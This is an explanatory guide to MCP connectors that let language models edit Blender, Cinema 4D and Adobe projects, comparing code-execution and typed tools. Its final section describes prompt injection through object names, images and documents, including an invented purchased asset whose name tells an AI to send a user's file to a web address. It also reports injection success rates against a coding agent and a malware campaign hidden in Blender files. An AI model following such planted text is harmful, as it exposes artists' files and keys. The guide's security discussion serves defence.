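# Connecting language models to professional creative software: how the connectors work and how to use them safely

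## What happens when a language model edits a project through a connector

A connector for creative software links a language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a program for making images, films, 3D scenes or music. The model can use the connector to read and change the project open in the program, for instance by renaming layers, moving objects or correcting the colour of a clip. The connectors that Adobe, Maxon and Blender's developers announced in 2026 all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP lets an AI application find and call functions that other software offers.

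The user types a request in ordinary language and gets back a changed project, without needing to program. If the model misunderstands the request, the resulting errors end up in the working file.

### Why a model can operate a creative program

Creative programs had scripting interfaces long before language models could write usable code. A scripting interface is a set of commands that lets a short program do what a person does with a mouse and menus. Blender, a free and open-source 3D program, has an API (application programming interface) that gives Python code access to a scene's objects, materials and render settings. Adobe's Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere accept scripts and plug-ins in JavaScript, and Maxon's 3D program Cinema 4D also runs Python. Studios use these interfaces to do dull jobs, such as exporting one design in many sizes, and to build their own tools. The Blender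 Foundation, which maintains Blender, keeps its interface open to individuals and companies, including for uses outside its own mission, and regards this as part of the freedom that Blender's software licence grants.

Language models can write Python, and Blender's commands are publicly documented, but a language model on its own only produces text. The connector carries that text into Blender and returns the program's response to the model. Anthropic's *Claude for Creative Work* (2026) describes the Blender connector as a natural-language interface to the Python API. That description is accurate and also shows the connector's limits, because a person who can script Blender could already do everything the model does through it.

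Scripting interfaces were also designed on the assumption that users could trust the scripts they ran. A Blender script is ordinary Python, so it can open files and network connections as well as move objects. That was tolerable when users ran scripts they had written or chosen to install, but with a connector, the model writes a new script for each request.

### The parts of a connector

A model's request passes through several pieces of software before reaching the scene. The client is the AI application the user talks to, such as Claude Desktop, and it sends the model's requests to the MCP server. The MCP server is the program that lists the available tools and carries out calls to them. A tool is a function the model may call, with a name, a description and defined inputs. An add-on is code that runs inside the creative application and receives commands from the MCP server. The connector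 is the server plus any add-on.

Terms vary a little between documents. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the "host" and reserves "client" for a component inside it that holds the connection to one server. Most installation guides and Blender's developers use "client" for the whole application.

Blender has no built-in way to connect to a language model. According to its installation page, the user needs version 5.1 or newer and three separate downloads: the add-on, a client and the MCP server. Anthropic's *Using the Blender Connector in Claude* describes a shorter route through Claude Desktop. The user adds the connector from a directory in the client, then drags an install link into the Blender window twice, once to add the repository and once to install the add-on. Each session, the user starts the connection from a tab in Blender's sidebar. The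 connector does not work from Claude's website, because Blender has to run on the same machine as the client. Cinema 4D needs none of this installation because Maxon includes the server in the program, switched off until the user enables it.

MCP standardises only the communication between client and server. Each connector's developers choose the format for messages between the server and the add-on, so users can pair incompatible ones without realising it. The listing for *blender-lab-mcp-client* in Glama, a directory of MCP servers, describes two unrelated Blender projects whose add-ons both listen on port 9876 of the user's machine. One project ends each message with a line break and the other with a null byte. If a user pairs the server from the first project with the add-on from the second, every call fails, and the error messages look like a broken connection. Users can avoid this by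 taking the server and add-on from the same project, or by checking that the server's developer built it for that add-on.

### Listing tools and calling a tool

The client and server exchange messages in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for asking another program to run a function.

With the first, `tools/list`, the client asks the server which tools it has. A server with a single tool might answer like this:

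```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "run_python",
        "description": "Run Python code in the open Blender scene.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "code": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["code"]
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

This example uses an invented tool and a simplified message. The `inputSchema` field specifies what a valid call must contain, here one piece of text named `code`. The client gives the model the tools' names, descriptions and schemas along with the user's request. The model therefore picks a tool based largely on its description, which the server's developer wrote.

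The second message, `tools/call`, asks the server to run one of the tools:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "run_python",
    "arguments": {
      "code": "import bpy\nresult = len(bpy.context.scene.objects)"
    }
  }
}
```

`bpy` is Blender's Python library, and the code counts the objects in the scene. The server replies with text, an image or structured data. Real requests also include a `_meta` field with the protocol version and the client's capabilities. In the July 2026 version, every request includes this field because MCP no longer keeps a session between messages.

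`run_python` is a code-execution tool. It runs any code the model writes, and that code can do anything the application can. A server can instead offer typed tools, each of which does one kind of operation, such as setting an object's position, and accepts only inputs of a stated form. Both kinds of tool use the same messages. Servers may also offer "resources", which are data for the model to read, and "prompts", which are reusable templates, but only tools change a project.

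The Model Context Protocol specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on the conversation. Its tools section recommends that client makers always let a person refuse a call, but the protocol doesn't prescribe how clients should ask. Whether the user sees an approval prompt, a request to allow a tool call before it runs, depends on the client and its settings.

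### One request, step by step

In this invented example, a Blender scene of an apartment contains 400 objects. Several people have worked on it, and the objects have names like `Cube.017` and `chair_final2`. Background furniture makes up 120 of the objects and is modelled in much more detail than the camera will show. The user opens the scene, starts the connection and asks Claude Desktop to rename every object to match what it is and to lower the detail of the background furniture.

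The client sends this prompt and the list of tools to the model, which responds with a tool call. A sensible first call only reads the project, using code that lists each object's name, type, size, position and number of polygons (the flat faces that make up a 3D surface).

The client passes the call to the MCP server, which repackages it for the add-on. According to the developer's documentation on Glama, the add-on from Blender's developers receives a message with the type `execute` and a field containing the Python code. This add-on has no list of named commands. It runs the code against the open scene, returns a status of `ok` or `error` with the result, and closes the connection. The server converts this into an MCP reply, and the client adds the reply to the conversation.

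The model now has 400 lines of text and has to work out from them that `Cube.017` is a lampshade. It has no other view of the scene unless a tool returns a picture. Blender's developers published some results of their own that show how this goes. They had a model look through the Classroom demo file for objects with many polygons that appear small on screen, and it picked out two, a wall alphabet with 20,000 polygons and a coat with 37,000. The finding was useful, but the count was wrong. The model's first analysis had considered only the modifiers that affect the working view, and so missed one that doubles the coat's polygons in the final render. (A modifier is an operation that Blender applies on top of an object's stored shape.)

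Renaming involves a different sort of judgement. In another test, the developers asked the model to fix only typing errors in names. It corrected the spelling of one name and the capital letter in another, but it also changed `GRP-rocks` to `GRP-pebbles` because the scene contained pebbles and no rocks. The new name is probably better, but the old one was not a typing error, and any script outside the file that looked for `GRP-rocks` would no longer find it.

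Back in the apartment, suppose that the model has renamed everything and has put `BG-` in front of the names of background items. For the second half of the job it sends this code:

```python
import bpy

for obj in bpy.context.scene.objects:
    if obj.name.startswith("BG-"):
        reduce = obj.modifiers.new("Reduce", "DECIMATE")
        reduce.ratio = 0.5
```

The loop gives each background item a Decimate modifier, which reduces the number of faces on its surface, here by about half. But one of the items with a `BG-` name is the light inside a floor lamp. A light has no surface, so the code stops there with an error. The server reports the error in a result with `isError` set to true. The protocol's maintainers recommend that clients show such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. The model adds a condition that skips anything without a surface and resends the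 loop, which then runs to the end.

The scene now has a fault. If the first run stopped after 70 of the 120 pieces, those 70 now have two modifiers and about a quarter of their faces, while the other 50 have one modifier and half their faces. The reply to the second call reports success and won't show the doubled modifiers unless the code happened to count them. The conversation contains a record of the first attempt, but the protocol and the add-on's connection don't. The model could have used that record to clear the first set of modifiers before trying again, but nothing in the system requires it to.

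Finally, the model tells the user what it has done. The changes are now in the open session, and closing the file without saving would discard them. Anthropic tells users that changes reach the disk when the user saves in Blender. That is true of edits like these, but a script the model writes can also save the file through Blender's Python API.

### Changing a file, making an image and giving advice

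A connector lets a language model change the project itself. An image generator produces a new file, which the user can discard, and a chatbot that explains how to reduce polygons leaves the decision and the work to the user. Maxon distinguishes its server from image generators in its marketing, saying that the server lets an assistant operate Cinema 4D's tools to produce scene data that an artist can inspect and adjust. Adobe (2026) similarly promises that Photoshop layers and Premiere sequences will remain editable after an outside agent has changed them.

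This is an advantage for professional work, because someone who has to animate a camera through an apartment can't use a flat image of it. But the model also acts with the user's permissions. Blender's developers warn on the Blender page that the server runs code from a language model with no guards to stop it from deleting the user's data or sending it elsewhere. They recommend using a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer isolated from the real one, or a system that holds nothing sensitive. Names and notes inside a project also reach the model through tool results. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows text in a file, asset or web page as an instruction when it should treat it only as data.

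Some products called "connectors" do much less than edit a project. Anthropic announced eight connectors for creative work in April 2026. The one for Ableton, which makes the music program Live, grounds Claude's answers in the official documentation, and the one for Splice searches a catalogue of royalty-free samples. As Anthropic describes them, neither changes a song. The SketchUp connector produces a starting model that the user then opens and refines in the program. The Autodesk Fusion connector creates and modifies 3D models, and the Affinity connector adjusts images in batches and renames layers. The Resolume connector controls live visuals in real time, so the audience may see a mistake as soon as the performer does. Anyone judging a connector should first find out whether it can change anything and, if so, whether it changes a copy, creates a new file or edits the project in use.

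### How connectors spread

MCP first shipped in November 2024, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026). Hobbyists used it for 3D work before the software companies did. In May 2025, Hackaday's *MCP Blender Addon Lets AI Take The Wheel And Wield The Tools* (2025) presented a community server for Blender and showed a model building a beach scene from a public asset library and a cabin in the woods from a reference picture. The article warned that the server worked by allowing arbitrary Python to run. The server is still available, now as mcp-for-blender, according to its package page, PyPI's *blender-mcp is now mcp-for-blender*. Older guides use the old name, and the project is separate from the server that Blender's developers later made.

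Anthropic's eight connectors followed on 28 April 2026. Blender Lab, the Blender Foundation's programme for experimental features, made the Blender connector, which uses MCP and so also works with other companies' models. On 28 July, the protocol's maintainers released the version that removed sessions. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP's development kits at more than 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year. Those figures cover every industry and include automatic downloads by build systems, so they are a poor guide to how many artists use a connector.

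Maxon followed on 30 September 2026, as Moltenbrey reported in *MCP* (2026), with a server built into Cinema 4D 2026.4 for Windows and macOS. Maxon officially supports Claude Desktop and ChatGPT Desktop, and other clients may work without support, according to Stout in *Cinema 4D MCP server*. On 10 November Adobe previewed local MCP connections for Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects, which let another company's agent change native project files on the user's computer. Adobe had already joined the April launch with a connector that draws on more than 50 tools from its applications. The local connections are not yet on general release, and a private beta is planned for early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Adobe Previews Local AI Agents for Four Creative Cloud Apps* (2026).

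The April launch also set off a dispute among Blender's users, because Anthropic had at the same time become a Corporate Patron of the Blender Development Fund, at €240,000 a year. *AI developer Anthropic becomes Blender’s latest Corporate Patron* (Thacker, 2026) equated this to the salaries of about four full-time developers. Some users called it a smart move and others swore never to donate again. Many artists object to generative AI itself, and some feared that the money would buy influence. Blender Foundation's *Funding Policy* gives donors no power over decisions and says that membership does not imply agreement with a donor's aims, and Thacker estimated that a single patron supplied only about 7 per cent of total funding. But patrons do get a contact on the board, and the Foundation discusses its annual planning with corporate members. On 1 May the Foundation's chairman apologised in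 *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies* (Siddi, 2026) for not having consulted contributors first, and turned the membership into a one-off donation. He promised firmer procedures for accepting money and a clear position on generative AI, and wrote that Blender had no generative AI functions and planned none. The connector fits that statement in the narrow sense that it is a separate download. *Anthropic’s patronage of Blender downgraded to one-off donation* (Thacker, 2026) quotes a thread in which Siddi said that he saw Anthropic as no different from other large corporate donors but respected that many people felt otherwise, and that a plain donation required no formal relationship. GamingOnLinux's *Blender change the Anthropic AI funding deal* (2026) argued that the Foundation should have had an AI policy before it took money from an AI company. A draft on Blender's developer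 forum, the *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, would let contributors use AI help for code and text if they take responsibility for the result, but would exclude AI-generated images and 3D assets.

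## Choosing a connector: fixed tools or free code, local or hosted

A connector's risk depends mostly on whether its developers limit the model to typed tools or let it run any code it writes, and on whether the connector is local or hosted. A local connector acts on the program open on the user's computer, while a hosted one runs on a vendor's servers and works on files the user uploads.

A product's name is a poor guide to whether its connector offers fixed tools or runs free code, and whether it is local or hosted. Cinema 4D has two unrelated servers, Blender has at least two, and Adobe uses MCP both for a service inside chatbots and for a planned connection to Photoshop on the desktop.

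### Letting the model write code

The server from Blender's developers runs Python that the model writes, and in their tests this handled a wide range of tasks. In a demo file of scattered pebbles, the model found the seven objects that use a particular material. It also explained the node setup (a diagram of linked operations that produces the geometry) that scatters the pebbles, drew four coloured frames around parts of the setup and saved a written analysis in the file. With typed tools, a developer would have had to foresee that someone might want a node setup documented. Blender's developers add that success depends on the model, and they list jobs they haven't yet explored, such as translating every name in a file from French to English.

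The community server, mcp-for-blender, also relies on code. According to its documentation, *BlenderMCP*, the model writes Python for modelling, materials and animation, and a tool named `execute_blender_code` runs it. The server has eight other tools, mostly for things that Python inside Blender does not provide on its own:

- `look` returns pictures of the scene from the working view, the camera or several angles at once.
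- `get_scene_info` returns one line per object, with whichever details the model asks for.
- Three tools search for, import or generate 3D models and other assets, using outside services.
- One tool reports which versions and services are active, and two control the project's collection of usage data.

The pictures would help in the apartment scene, because without them the model would have to guess from names and measurements that `Cube.017` is a lampshade.

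A code-execution tool can access the user's files and the network, and it is also hard to supervise. The model writes a new program for each request, so one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good. To know what a call will do before allowing it, the user has to read the Python code.

Some failures are obvious because Python stops with an error, as it did at the light in the floor lamp, but others produce no error. For example, a script that selects background furniture by searching object names for "chair" will miss an armchair called `Cube.112` and still report success.

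The mcp-for-blender server has a safe mode, off by default, that partly addresses this problem. It checks each script before running it and blocks code that reads or writes files directly, starts other programs, uses the network or installs something that keeps running afterwards. The server returns the reason to the model, which can try again. Safe mode still permits ordinary Blender work, including saving, so a script that deletes half the scene and saves the file would pass. Python also has many indirect ways of reaching the blocked functions, so a check like this will catch careless code more reliably than code written to evade it.

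### Restricting the model to typed tools

The independent project mcp-cinema4d takes the opposite approach. Its documentation, reproduced in Claude Code Marketplaces' *Mcp Cinema4d*, lists 72 tools for jobs such as creating a camera, assigning a material or setting a keyframe. Five are hidden until the user turns them on: `exec_python`, which runs free code, and four tools for controlling several copies of Cinema 4D at once. An earlier edition of the documentation, *mcp cinema4d*, listed 61 tools, so users should check the list for their installed version.

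The server passes each call to a plug-in inside Cinema 4D, and the plug-in carries it out in the open session. One of the developers' sample requests, similar to the apartment job, is to lower the level of detail by one on every Subdivision Surface, an object that smooths a model by adding polygons.

A typed tool can include checks that a model might leave out when writing its own script. If a model uses mcp-cinema4d to change "Cube" and the scene contains several objects with that name, the call fails and the error lists up to five candidates with their full paths, so the model can choose one. Cinema 4D's scripting function for finding an object by name returns the first match, so a script that relies on it could change the wrong cube without warning.

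A typed tool for the apartment could prevent the fault described earlier, in which a repeated script gave 70 pieces of furniture two Decimate modifiers each. This invented definition accepts one object and a ratio:

```json
{
  "name": "set_face_reduction",
  "description": "Set the share of faces to keep on one mesh object. Replaces any earlier setting made with this tool.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
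    "properties": {
      "object_name": { "type": "string" },
      "ratio": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.25, "maximum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["object_name", "ratio"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The developer, not the model, writes the code behind it:

```python
def set_face_reduction(object_name, ratio):
    obj = bpy.data.objects.get(object_name)
    if obj is None or obj.type != "MESH":
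        raise ValueError(f"{object_name} is not a mesh object")
    mod = obj.modifiers.get("Reduce")
    if mod is None:
        mod = obj.modifiers.new("Reduce", "DECIMATE")
    mod.ratio = ratio
```

If the model calls this tool twice on the same chair, the second call finds the existing modifier and sets the same ratio again, so the chair keeps half its faces. A call on the light inside the floor lamp returns an error and changes nothing. The schema sets a minimum ratio of 0.25, so if the server enforces it, the model can't reduce a sofa to a few triangles by passing 0.01.

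This safety makes the work slower. If each tool accepts one object, the model has to produce 520 calls for the invented job, 400 for the names and 120 for the furniture. A loop in Python does the same work in a few lines. Developers can reduce the number of calls with tools that accept a list of objects, or with a tool like mcp-cinema4d's `batch`, which carries out several operations in one call.

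### Why typed tools do not settle the matter

No developer foresees every request. Suppose a Blender server has tools for renaming and moving objects but none for reducing detail. A model with only those tools could tell the user that it can't reduce the furniture's detail, or it could try something close, such as moving the furniture out of the camera's view. If the server also offers a code-execution tool, the model has an easy alternative, because it can write code for requests the other tools don't cover.

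For this reason, adding typed tools to a server that also runs free code does little to limit what the model can do, though it may make common jobs more reliable. The mcp-cinema4d developers describe the group of tools containing `exec_python` as "escape hatches", and they report that Maxon's built-in server for Cinema 4D also has a tool called `exec_python`. A user who turns that server on should check the tool list for it and not assume that an official server offers only typed tools.

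A typed tool can also let the model run free code. Cinema 4D lets artists attach Python to objects in a scene, for example through a "Python tag", and runs that code when it evaluates the scene. If a tool lets the model create a Python tag and fill in its text, the model can run any Python code it writes. The mcp-cinema4d developers found five types of scene element that allow this and put them behind a separate switch, which is also off by default. Someone judging another connector can check whether any tool accepts text that the application will later run, such as a script, an expression or a macro.

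A typed tool can do serious damage even without free code. By default, mcp-cinema4d offers tools that delete objects, open and save files, and trigger Cinema 4D's own menu commands. On Claude Code Marketplaces, the developers advise treating the connection "like a local shell, not a sandbox", meaning like a command line that can make real changes to the computer.

Typed tools can also fail without reporting an error. On Cinema 4D 2026, the operation that turns an object into editable polygons sometimes removes the original without inserting a replacement. The mcp-cinema4d developers attribute this to changes between builds of the program. On some builds, the tool that lists the available building blocks for materials can return an empty list in the same form as a successful answer, so a model could easily conclude that none exist. The developers document both problems, and a project's list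 of known limitations is often more useful for choosing a connector than its list of features.

When a model keeps using free code for the same kind of job, it makes sense to write a typed tool for that job. The user can keep free code off for everyday work and turn it on for the occasional request that no tool covers. This works only if someone reviews the code the model has run.

### What stays on the computer with a local connector

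A local connector works on the real project. It can read linked textures, use the artist's installed plug-ins and leave the result in the open session, where the artist can continue by hand. Any mistakes also end up in that session. All the Blender and Cinema 4D servers described so far are local.

A local connector makes its edits on the user's own machine, but if the model runs on a company's servers, everything it receives about the scene goes to that company. The mcp-cinema4d developers warn that this includes object names, material settings and the paths of imported files, and that the client may log them too. Object names alone may reveal confidential character names from an unreleased film. The developers advise anyone working under a confidentiality agreement to check with the studio or its lawyers first.

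Some users can avoid this by running the model on their own machine. Blender's developers point users to the documentation of llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on an ordinary computer. Running a model locally gives users more privacy, but models that fit on a workstation are usually weaker than the best commercial ones.

A local connector may also contact other services. With mcp-for-blender, the language model can download assets from Poly Haven, Sketchfab and Poly Pizza, and request new 3D models from generators such as Tripo and Hunyuan3D. These downloads come with licence terms. Everything on Poly Haven is free to use without credit, but about 69 per cent of Poly Pizza's catalogue requires crediting the creator. On import, the add-on writes the credit line into the object's properties, where later users of the file can find it.

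A local connector works only while the application is running, and its server and add-on have to match. An old mcp-cinema4d plug-in, for example, answers newer calls with "unknown command". Other software can also get into the application through its link to the server. According to *BlenderMCP*, the add-on's connection has no password or encryption, so anyone who can reach its port can run Python in Blender. By default only programs on the same computer can reach it, and the developers advise users to keep that setting unless they trust the network. The add-on opens the port whenever Blender starts, even if the user doesn't plan to use a model.

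### Adobe's hosted connectors

Adobe's existing connectors work inside other companies' chatbots. According to Adobe's overview, they use MCP and can edit images, create designs, modify documents, resize videos and search the user's Creative Cloud assets, depending on the connector. Adobe (2026) announced in June that it was bringing its tools to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Slack. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Adobe brings Photoshop & Acrobat to Gemini, Claude* that the Gemini version arrived in September with tools from Photoshop, Lightroom, Adobe Express and Firefly.

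A hosted connector gives the user less control over the project but is much simpler to set up, with no add-on to match with a server and no open port on the user's machine. The model can't reach the rest of the disk through the connector, so a bad edit damages the uploaded copy and leaves the original intact. But the file itself leaves the computer, rather than just a list of object names. The connector may also have access to a Creative Cloud account, where a careless user could expose more than they would in a single upload.

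Hosted connectors also tend to offer less. Adobe's executives told Axios that the Claude version is a lighter-weight form of the assistant in Firefly, the company's AI studio, and that its features depend on what each chatbot supports (*Adobe brings agentic AI to Firefly, with Claude next*, 2026). The same request may therefore work in one chatbot and fail in another. In November, Adobe and Google were still planning to add Acrobat to the Gemini version, EconoTimes reported. The vendor can also change the tools on its servers without the user installing anything, so a workflow that ran last month may behave differently today.

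Manual editing has restored some of the missing control. Stout reports in *Adobe ChatGPT plugin gets interactive editing* that Adobe has put brushes and sliders in side panels within ChatGPT, so the user can paint over the area to change or adjust the contrast by hand. For a small correction, this is quicker than describing the change in words.

### Adobe's planned local integrations

Adobe has not yet shipped the local integrations that it previewed in November 2026, so nobody can choose them for production work.

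The demonstration shows what local access would add. According to GameBusiness.jp's *Adobe MAX 2026* (2026), ChatGPT edited a layered Photoshop file of a poster for a DJ event. It was asked to make a version for each performer, lay the posters out in two sizes and translate the São Paulo version into Portuguese. It produced nine posters side by side in one document, all with their layers intact. In another of Adobe's examples, a user deleted a partner's logo from one item in a campaign and the agent made the same change in the rest.

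An agent that applies one edit across a whole campaign, as in the logo example, can save an afternoon, but if the edit is wrong, every file needs repair. Adobe says that users can step in at any moment. How much that helps will depend on whether the agent pauses between files, so a buyer should ask whether it does. Adobe also expects agents to combine its tools with others, reading a brief from Google Docs and posting the result in Slack. The connection to Photoshop is then local, but the brief and the finished work pass through other companies' servers.

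In *« Vous restez notre client »*, Guyot (2026) interviewed Adobe's chief technology officer, Ely Greenfield, about the plan and noted that several questions remained, including how far agents will be able to act and on what terms. Until Adobe publishes a list of tools, nobody outside the company can say whether the integrations will accept free code or only typed operations.

Adobe users do not have to wait for local access. *Exploring AI Integrations with Adobe Photoshop, InDesign and Premiere Pro* (Chambers, 2025) introduced adb-mcp, a set of open-source servers that let a model control those three programs using only publicly available parts. It was released in June 2025 as an independent project, and anyone considering it should ask the same questions about it as about the community servers for Blender.

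### The connectors compared

| Connector | What the model can call | Free code | Where the edits happen | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender Lab server | Python for any task in the scene | Yes, with no guards | Open Blender session | Available, for Blender 5.1 or newer |
| mcp-for-blender | Nine tools, including one that runs Python | Yes, with an optional safe mode | Open Blender session | Available, for Blender 3.0 or newer |
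| mcp-cinema4d | 72 tools, 67 of them on by default | Off by default | Open Cinema 4D session | Available, for Cinema 4D 2026 |
| Maxon's built-in server | Cinema 4D tools, including `exec_python` | Yes, once the user enables the server and if `exec_python` is active | Open Cinema 4D session | Available, from version 2026.4 |
| Adobe's chatbot connectors | Image, design, document and video tasks | Not among the tasks Adobe lists | Adobe's service, reached through a chatbot | Available, with features that vary by chatbot |
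| Adobe's local integrations | No tool list published | Unknown | Native files on the user's computer | Previewed, private beta due in early 2027 |

For Cinema 4D 2026.4 and later, even the mcp-cinema4d developers recommend starting with Maxon's server, which needs no installation and comes with support. They suggest their own server for versions 2026.0 to 2026.3, for controlling several copies of the program, and for people who want to read or change the source code. Users should not connect both servers to the same client, because the model would then have two overlapping sets of tools.

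### Working on files from the command line

A model can also do without a live session. Blender can open a file with no window, run a script and quit:

```
blender --background apartment_copy.blend --python reduce.py
```

A client that can run terminal commands doesn't need an MCP server or add-on for this. CLI-Anything, a 2026 project, extends the idea by building command-line interfaces that agents can use to operate applications.

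The main advantage is that input and output stay separate. If the last line of `reduce.py` saves the result under a new name, a script that fails halfway leaves no new file. The model corrects the script and reruns it on the same untouched copy, so no chair ends up with two modifiers. The script also remains as a file for colleagues to read, and the studio can run it on the next scene without a model.

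The user can't watch the furniture change on screen, and the script works from the last saved version of the scene, so it misses any unsaved edits in another Blender window. The model can render pictures to check its work, but that takes time. Errors are also easy to overlook, because Blender can report a normal exit after a script fails unless the user adds the option `--python-exit-code`. Working on files makes mistakes easier to discard, but a client that can run any terminal command can still execute any code with the full permissions of the user's account.

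### Choosing for the apartment scene

The choice for the 400-object job comes down to five steps.

1. **Decide what may leave the computer.** Suppose that the client's contract allows the studio to use Claude but no other outside service (an invented condition). Object names and pictures of the scene may then go to Anthropic. Asset libraries, 3D generators and the connector's own collection of usage data have to be off.

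2. **Find the connectors that can open the project.** The scene is a Blender file, which leaves the two Blender servers and the command line. Adobe's connectors are for other kinds of work.

3. **Match each operation to a tool.** In mcp-for-blender, `get_scene_info` can list the objects and `look` can show them. Apart from `execute_blender_code`, none of its nine tools renames an object or adds a modifier, so both changes need code.

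4. **Decide what to do about the missing tools.** For a single scene, writing typed tools would probably take longer than checking the model's script. A studio that cleans up a scene every week should build a small server with a renaming tool and `set_face_reduction`, and leave free code out of it.

5. **Split the job between the live session and the command line.** Renaming calls for judgement, and the artist may want to correct the model along the way, so a live session suits it. The furniture needs the same operation 120 times. Once the artist has approved the list of background pieces, a script can do that on a saved copy without a window.

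The best choice for this scene is mcp-for-blender in safe mode, with its outside services turned off and a copy of the file open, followed by a command-line run for the furniture. A studio that prefers the official server can use it for the same job, but should keep it away from sensitive data, as its developers advise. If the contract also ruled out Claude, the studio would need to run a model on its own hardware, and should test it on 20 objects before using it on 400.

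## How files, assets and connectors can be used to attack

An outsider can attack through the text a model reads, the code stored in a project file, the local port between the server and the add-on, or the connector software itself. Planted text works only if the model follows it, but planted code works once it runs, however careful the model is.

Criminals have already used Blender files to steal passwords from artists, though without using a connector. There appears to be no publicly confirmed attack on a real user through a connector for creative software. The public evidence on connectors consists of demonstrations and vulnerability reports, one of them about a server with 600,000 downloads.

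### Prompt injection through project content

A model receives the user's request and the results of tool calls as text in the same conversation. Developers train models to treat tool results as data, but text in a result can still lead a model to do something the user never asked for. To exploit this, an attacker needs to control some of the text that the model will read during the job. A creative project has many places to put such text, including object names, text layers, image metadata and reviewers' comments.

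The mcp-cinema4d developers warn on Claude Code Marketplaces that malicious text in a scene can lead the model to run any Python if the `exec_python` tool is on. They advise users not to import untrusted Cinema 4D, FBX or Alembic files while it is on. FBX and Alembic are formats for moving work between 3D programs. Converting an asset to one of them may remove its scripts, but the object names normally survive.

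Writing in a picture can have the same effect. If the model looks at pictures of the scene, a poster or book cover on an imported object could carry instructions. *Extended to Reality* (2026) studies attacks in which someone places an object with writing on it, such as a whiteboard, in a 3D environment and the model gives a misleading description. The writing has to work from different viewpoints and in different light, so an attacker would probably find an object's name easier to use.

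Text can also come from outside the project. If an agent reads a brief from Google Docs, anyone who can edit the brief can put text in front of the model. Intezer (2026) demonstrated this kind of attack on Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. When the user made a routine request, such as asking for a summary of some documentation, Kiro fetched a page with hidden instructions to write files. The attack worked with Kiro's default settings. A client that can fetch web pages and control Blender can also read outside text and write files.

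### A purchased asset in the apartment scene

Suppose the artist buys a sideboard from an online marketplace and imports it into the apartment before the clean-up. The sideboard and its details are invented. It adds nine objects to the scene, and the seller has given one of them, a drawer handle, a name that reads like an instruction to an AI tool to send a file from the user's home folder to a web address as part of the job.

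To rename everything, the model has to read every name, so it requests a list of objects from the server. The handle's name arrives in the same list as `Cube.017`. The model may ignore the instruction in the handle's name or point it out to the artist. If it follows the instruction, it writes a script that renames all the objects and also opens and sends the file.

On a server that runs arbitrary code without checks, that script has all the permissions it needs. The artist sees a tidy scene and a success message. If the client shows the script before running it, the artist might notice a few odd lines among hundreds of ordinary ones.

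The job also removes the evidence from the scene, because the model renames the handle to something like `sideboard_handle_left`. The seller's text then remains only in the conversation and the original download.

The safe mode in mcp-for-blender would block a script that opened the file or contacted the address directly, but not one that only damaged the scene. The seller would have much less to gain if the server offered only a renaming tool and `set_face_reduction`, since the worst result would be wrong names and furniture with too little detail.

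Besides private files, an attacker could steal the artist's keys to online services. According to *BlenderMCP*, users can store their keys for Sketchfab and several 3D generators in the add-on's preferences so that the keys survive a restart. Code running inside Blender could read those keys, and the attacker could then use the services at the artist's expense.

### How often injection succeeds

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the model, the client and the wording of the attack. Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger put the success rate of one attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 80 per cent. The agent was running Opus 5 in "auto mode", which is meant to protect users from injection. This result shows what a skilled attacker can do to a recent agent, but it doesn't measure how often a planted object name would work in Blender. A studio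 could estimate that rate by planting harmless instructions in a test scene and running the same job many times with its own model, client and tools.

An injection can be difficult to recognise even afterwards. In *COMPROMISED MCP KEY*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user of Google's design tool Stitch and coding tool Antigravity described how the agent changed their design, opened an unrelated article on an unfamiliar website and downloaded a 10.3 KB file. The user blamed a hidden instruction in the project, but the agent may have miscopied a genuine download link. The log contains two long, very similar web addresses, and the one that led to the article lacks the word "google" that appears in the other.

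### Code inside project files

A project file can contain programs as well as shapes and colours. The Blender manual page *Scripts y seguridad* describes two kinds of code that can run automatically when someone opens a .blend file: text blocks that the file's author has marked to load at the start, and drivers, which are short Python expressions that control values such as the angle of a joint. Riggers, who build the controls for animated characters, depend on both.

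Blender doesn't run these scripts automatically unless the user allows it. When a file tries to run one, Blender shows a dialog where the user can allow or ignore the scripts. Many artists who work with rigs turn on the "Auto Run Python Scripts" preference to avoid this dialog, and attackers have exploited that.

Uzan's *Morphisec Thwarts Russian-Linked StealC V2 Campaign Targeting Blender Users* describes a campaign that had been running for at least six months. The attackers uploaded free models, including two spacesuits, to the marketplace CGTrader. One file contained an altered version of `Rig_Ui.py`, a script that normally draws the control panel for a character. If Blender's auto-run setting was on, the script downloaded further programs, which installed StealC V2 and set it to start whenever Windows started. StealC V2 steals data, and criminals could rent it for 200 dollars a month.

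The attackers needed to control only the file to get passwords from more than 23 browsers and data from over 15 cryptocurrency wallets, along with messaging and email accounts. A user who opened the file would see a model of a spacesuit. Antivirus software was little help, because many of the files had very low detection rates on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners. Titterington (2025), in *Malware hiding in a 3D model*, notes that the attack needed no flaw in Blender, since running scripts is a standard feature. She adds that company security teams often don't know what specialised programs can do.

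A connector can make this kind of attack easier. Blender's dialog asks a person whether to run a file's scripts, but a script that opens another file can mark that file as trusted and skip the dialog. A model following an injected instruction could write such a script. Even an honest request carries some risk, because a model asked to get a purchased rig working may find a script inside the file and run it. The auto-run setting doesn't apply to scripts that someone starts deliberately, or to rendering with Freestyle, Blender's script-based system for drawing outlines.

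The auto-run preference also applies when Blender runs without a window, as in the command-line job for the furniture. A studio that normally lets scripts run automatically should add `--disable-autoexec` to that command when the scene contains purchased assets. The free add-on *BlendGuard* (Arthur-Dutra) lists the code a file would run without executing it.

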